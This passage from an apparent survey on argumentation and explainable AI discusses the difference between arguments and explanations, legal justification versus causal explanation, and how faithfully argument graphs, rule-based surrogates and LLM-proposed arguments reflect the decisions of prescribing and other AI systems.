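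*GRASP* (2026) tries to isolate one of these questions with a prompt. It instructs a language model to rank arguments only by how well they withstand the attacks in a debate, and to ignore truth, style and persuasiveness. This makes clear what the ranking is supposed to measure, although a model may still favor a well-written argument. Because the ranking is meant to ignore truth, a false argument can come first if nobody in the debate has answered it.

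The checklist also needs to test whether all the accepted conclusions are consistent with each other. A program can apply the strict rules to them and look for contradictions before it shows a doctor anything. That would catch the recommendation both to give and not to give betablockers, but somebody would still have to look through all the layers for the cause.

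## Whether an argument for a decision explains it

A set of arguments can pass all these checks and still not explain what someone wants to understand. A falling barometer is a good argument that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm. Low air pressure explains both, and the storm would come even if somebody jammed the barometer's needle.

### Showing that something is so and showing why

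Arguments and explanations are easy to confuse because both answer the question "why?" with reasons. In *Argument and Explanation*, Hahn and Tešić (2023) give the example of finding nibbled cheese in the kitchen, which is an argument that there is a mouse. The mouse explains the nibbled cheese, but it is not an argument that something nibbled the cheese, because we can already see that. Arguments usually concern claims that are still uncertain, while explanations can concern facts that nobody doubts. They add that some cases are blurred and that the same words may serve as both an argument and an explanation.

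The philosopher Carl Hempel famously treated scientific explanations as a kind of argument, in which we explain an event by deducing it from true premises that include a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two kinds of counterexample. In one, we deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the way light travels, and this explains the shadow's length. We can deduce the pole's height from its shadow equally well, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

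The other kind of counterexample has an irrelevant premise. Table salt that a witch has touched with a wand always dissolves in water, so we can deduce that a particular sample of hexed salt will dissolve, although the hex has nothing to do with it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Classical arguments require minimal premises, but this does not exclude the hex. If the only available rule is about hexed salt, the conclusion does not follow without the premise that the salt is hexed. A prescribing program could have the same fault if it had a rule that patients with hypertension get diuretics when their birthday falls on a weekday. If diuretics suit everyone with hypertension, the rule never leads to a wrong prescription, but the birthday does not help explain why the drug is suitable.

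Bex and Walton distinguish arguing from explaining by purpose, because both can have the same logical form. A person argues to convince someone and explains to help them understand. "The Challenger spacecraft exploded because an O-ring failed" is therefore normally an explanation, since nobody needs convincing that it exploded.

The purpose also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose Smith asks a bank for credit and names Jones as a reference, and the only evidence that Jones is trustworthy is Smith's word. This argument is circular and worthless. But a circular explanation can be useful when the process it describes is circular. Bex and Walton's example is a diabetic whose weight gain raises his blood insulin level, which makes him eat more and gain more weight.

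The purpose of an answer determines which standard applies to it, but not whether it meets that standard. A forecaster who sincerely offers the barometer reading as an explanation of the storm has still not explained the storm.

If a program issues a storm warning whenever the barometer falls quickly, the barometer reading explains the warning, though not the storm. Similarly, a prescribing program might infer from a patient's inhaler that the patient has a lung disease, and therefore advise against betablockers. The inhaler helps to explain the advice but not the disease. The program should therefore report to the doctor that it inferred the disease from the inhaler, rather than write "lung disease because of inhaler", which could also mean that the inhaler caused the disease.

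### Justification, reconstruction and cause

Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, distinguish three kinds of account of a legal decision. A justification defends the decision as right. A rational reconstruction sets out the reasons that support it from the decision-makers' point of view, and even someone who disagrees with the decision-makers can give one. A causal explanation identifies what led them to decide as they did, which might include prejudice or a bribe.

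Their example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The majority justified the decision with a theory of constitutional interpretation and the division of power between the federal government and the states. A critic can reconstruct this reasoning fairly and still reject it. Someone looking for what caused the decision might instead consider the judges' political positions and religious convictions.

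The same distinctions apply to the recommendation of diuretics before A4:

| Account | What it must show | In the prescribing case |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The decision is right by the standards of the person defending it | The doctor agrees that emphysema rules out betablockers here |
| Rational reconstruction | Reasons support the decision by the decision-maker's standards | Under the hospital's rules, A3 removes A2 and leaves A1 |
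| Causal explanation | Certain facts or events led to the decision | The program applied the stored rules to the patient's record |

A doctor who thinks that a heart-selective betablocker would be safe can accept the reconstruction but not the justification.

Legal theorists also distinguish how a judge discovers an answer from how the judge justifies it. A judge may reach a conclusion partly by intuition and write the reasons afterwards. Rotolo and Sartor point out that discovery and justification interact, since a judge who cannot find a convincing justification may change the conclusion. But even an excellent written opinion is only limited evidence of why the judge reached the conclusion.

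### When a program decides by argument

A program that decides by argument seems to avoid this problem. Rotolo and Sartor note that such a system can explain its answer with the same inferences that produced it. The reasons it displays then also caused its output, so the rational reconstruction is also the causal explanation. Yin and colleagues call explanations drawn from such systems "by definition faithful", meaning that they report the reasoning that produced the decision.

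An argument for a decision explains it only if the program displays the arguments it actually used. The Dutch police fraud tool uses arguments to reach its decisions, but citizens read texts that people wrote to match the citizens' possible answers. These texts give sufficient reasons for the advice, but they don't record the arguments the program built. Another program might use a general-purpose solver to find an extension and then arrange its arguments as a dialogue. The dialogue wouldn't follow the order of the solver's search, but this hardly matters if any order would give the same result.

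The search order does matter when two arguments are tied, as A1 and A2 are once A4 has removed A3 and nobody has ranked the rules. A program that stops at the first preferred extension it finds may then display A1 as its reason for diuretics. The program did compute A1, but A1 does not explain why it chose diuretics over betablockers, since A2 was equally acceptable. An explanation can therefore come directly from an argument-based system and still be unfaithful about the choice the doctor is asking about.

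Shortening an explanation can also remove a step that decided the outcome, such as the emphysema before A4 is added. A developer can check for this by changing each fact, rule and ranking the explanation leaves out, one at a time, and rerunning the program. If the recommendation changes, the explanation omitted something that affects it.

Changing one item at a time is not always enough. Suppose the patient also has asthma, and a separate rule excludes betablockers for that reason. Removing either disease from the record would leave the recommendation unchanged, so the developer might conclude that neither matters. To see their effect, the developer has to remove both together.

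An explanation can meet these conditions and still show only why the program recommended a drug. To show why the drug is suitable, it must also include the reasons behind the rules, which the program can give only if somebody has entered them.

How far the reasons should go depends on the field. Rotolo and Sartor quote the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who held that a legal argument only has to show that a statement is justified within the existing legal order. A lawyer can therefore often stop at a valid statute, but a doctor with an unusual patient needs to know a rule's purpose to judge whether it applies.

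Faithfulness is valuable even when the rules are bad. If a program uses the rule about birthdays, a faithful explanation will mention the patient's birthday, and the doctor will see that something is wrong. An explanation that mentioned only hypertension would sound more sensible but would hide the fault.

### Argument graphs fitted afterwards

A neural network trained on past cases does not normally contain arguments that it could display. Rotolo and Sartor describe an argument-based explanation of such a system as a "parallel exercise" meant to mimic it. One way to do this is with a rule-based surrogate, a simpler set of rules that imitates the network:

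1. Run the network on many cases and record its outputs.
2. Use a learning program to find a small set of rules that predicts those outputs.
3. Build arguments from the rules, with attacks between conflicting ones.
4. For a new case, work out which arguments are acceptable and present them as the explanation.

The survey by Čyras and colleagues describes two methods that it classes as approximations. Sendi and others extracted rules from a group of neural networks and used an argumentation framework to explain the group's outputs. Timmer and others turned Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities, into graphs of supporting arguments. An argument graph fitted to an existing system can also be exact, as with PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them. The pages and links become arguments, and PageRank itself computes their strengths.

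If an argument graph only approximates the network, someone has to measure how faithful it is to the network. The simplest measure is how often the two give the same output. If they agree on 95 of 100 patients, then for the other five the graph supports an output that the network didn't give.

A surrogate model can match a network's outputs for different reasons. Suppose a network has learned to advise against betablockers for anyone who has visited a lung clinic. Most patients with emphysema have been to one, so a surrogate with the rule "emphysema, so no betablockers" predicts the network well and looks medically sound. But the network might recommend betablockers for a newly diagnosed patient who has not yet visited a clinic. To detect this difference, a tester has to use cases where the patient has emphysema but has not visited a clinic, or the reverse.

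In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) try to represent what happens inside a neural network by treating neurons, or groups of neurons, as arguments. One of their networks sorts news articles by topic. Its argument graph has three levels: the words of the article, 20 internal filters that respond to short phrases, and the predicted topic. The method traces the prediction back through the network and treats positive contributions as supports and negative contributions as attacks.

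The graph for one article contained 73 arguments, so users see only the three strongest supporters and attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of phrases that activate it.

Albini and colleagues tested whether such graphs reflect the network's inner workings. They made pairs of similar inputs, for example by translating a text into French and back, and kept the pairs that received nearly the same prediction. Across three networks, the internal activations within a pair still differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average. A method that compares only inputs and outputs would miss this difference. When they kept only the pairs with similar activations, the average difference between the strengths of the internal arguments fell by 32.2% to 55.8%.

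This suggests that the graphs reflect the networks' inner workings to some extent. However, in the version for tabular data, Albini and colleagues defined the strengths by the activations, so similar activations were bound to produce similar strengths. A harder test would be to switch off a filter that appears as a strong supporter and check whether the prediction weakens.

These graphs also use "argument" loosely. A filter that responds to certain phrases is not a set of premises joined to a conclusion, and a user cannot dispute it as they could dispute r3. By contrast, a rule-based surrogate gives reasons that are easy to discuss, but they may not reflect how the network reached its decision.

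### Are checkable arguments enough?

Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, argue that we do not need to understand the mechanism behind an AI's decision. Nobody can observe the neural processes behind a colleague's reasoning, so people rely on judging the arguments and evidence that others offer. They propose treating AI the same way, by checking its arguments instead of looking inside the model.

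In Cakar and Kristensson's system, a team of language-model agents, typically five to eight experts, writes a risk assessment. Another language model extracts the claims from the finished text. A classifier then labels pairs of claims as supporting, attacking or unrelated, and a solver looks for sets of claims that are acceptable together. Users can add a list of facts, and the program flags any claim that a fact attacks. In the demonstration, the researchers added facts that contradicted statements they had chosen by hand, and the program identified the attacks.

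Their position is strongest for advice that a reader can check completely. For example, whether a proof is valid does not depend on who wrote it. Similarly, a doctor who can verify the emphysema, the danger of betablockers and the benefits of diuretics does not need to know how the program found the argument.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because we consider who is arguing as well as what they say. A judge with a financial interest in a case should not decide it, however well they argue. Hahn and Tešić point out that how much an argument changes our beliefs should depend on the reliability of its source as well as its content. A method that ignores where an argument came from cannot take that reliability into account.

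The checks test only whether claims are consistent with one another and with the facts supplied, which is less than "verification" suggests. A false statement about a drug can pass here too, as it can in ArgMed-Agents. The program can also miss contradictions. In a test on short argumentative texts, the classifier it uses found only about 70% of the attacks, and a missed attack can leave a bad claim among the accepted ones. Cakar and Kristensson identify the classifier as the most important part to improve.

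Even a perfect graph would describe only the finished text, not the process that produced it. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants from a certain district, but a language model writes each rejection letter about the applicant's income. Every letter might contain a reasonable argument based on true premises. To discover the district's role, an auditor would have to compare many applicants or examine the lender's model. Checkable arguments can therefore be enough to judge a single piece of advice, but not to predict how a system will treat the next person.

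### Language models that propose the arguments

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the argument graph before the decision is made. A language model suggests arguments and the relations between them, and a formal solver works out which arguments to accept. The user can change the graph, for instance by adding a contraindication, and the solver recomputes the result. Each argument would also link to the passage it came from, so the user can check for invented claims.

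Yin and colleagues rank treatments but leave the decision to a clinician. They suggest that letting people challenge the graph would reduce the risk from false evidence supplied by a language model.

In both proposals, the result follows from the graph, whereas it need not follow from an explanation written afterwards. But the graph does not explain why the language model chose those arguments. A model biased towards diuretics could suggest four good reasons for them and one weak objection, and the solver would calculate from these that diuretics are the better choice. The doctor can add a stronger objection, but only if they think of one. Links to sources would show where the suggested arguments came from, but not which contrary passages the model left out. A second model instructed to look for objections might find some of what the first one missed.

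Vasileiou and colleagues describe a research direction and note that current prototypes work only in constrained settings. They ask whether correcting a graph would take longer than working alone, whether people and AI would make fewer errors together than either alone, and whether users could easily find and fix mistakes. The answers will probably depend on the task. A doctor may not want to edit a graph for a routine prescription, but might find it worthwhile for a patient with several illnesses and conflicting guidelines.
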